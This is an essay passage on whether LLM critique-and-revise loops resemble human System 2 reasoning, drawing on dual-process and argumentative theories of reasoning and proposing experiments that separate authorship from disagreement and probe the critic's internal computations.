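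If people are more critical because they disagree, a fresh context reproduces only part of the experiment, since the critic has no rival answer to defend. MirageCheck comes closer because the model produces a rival answer first. Its success fits this explanation, but the method also changed how the model examined the image. A more direct test would vary authorship and disagreement separately, by labeling a draft as the critic's own or another model's and testing each label with and without a rival answer.

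Like people, models correct an error more readily when it appears in someone else's message, but the comparison has limits, because labeling the message as someone else's doesn't remove blind spots in the model's weights. Telling a critic to disagree is also risky, since prompts that told models to find problems caused many false alarms.

Trouche and colleagues relate their findings to Mercier and Sperber's theory that human reasoning works best in conversation. People can begin with a weak argument and improve it when someone objects, which takes less effort than anticipating every objection. On this view, a loop with a separate critic is more like a discussion between two people than like one person's System 2 thinking. The proof systems with authors and referees fit this comparison well.

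### Function and mechanism

A critique-and-revise loop most resembles System 2 thinking in its outward behavior. It produces an answer, examines it and sometimes replaces it. These steps are visible in the prompts and text, whatever happens inside the network. The critic also receives the draft as a separate object, but whether the model reasons about the draft without letting it shape the verdict depends on the network's internal mechanism.

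Evans and Stanovich's evidence about people suggests one way to investigate that question: interfere with Type 2 processing and see how their answers change. In experiments on logic, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Time pressure or an extra memory task made people less accurate and more reliant on belief. If the task had only become harder, one would expect more random errors. A similar experiment on a model could limit the critic's reasoning and test whether it falls back on a particular plausible answer or makes errors of every kind.

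Brain imaging provides another kind of evidence, since different regions are active when people follow logic and when they follow belief. Researchers can examine a network's internal activity more directly than a brain's, so they could test whether critiquing depends on computations that drafting does not, and whether disabling those computations harms the critique but leaves the draft intact. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking coincides with shifts in a model's internal estimate of the answer. This is a step toward such a test, but it concerns backtracking within a chain of thought, not a separate critic.

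Another method is to compare people of differing cognitive ability, because performance that depends on Type 2 processing rises with ability, whereas Type 1 processing is largely independent of it. This would be difficult to apply to models, because larger or better-trained models tend to improve at both drafting and criticizing. Researchers would need models that differ in only one of these skills, such as versions of the same model with and without training as a critic.
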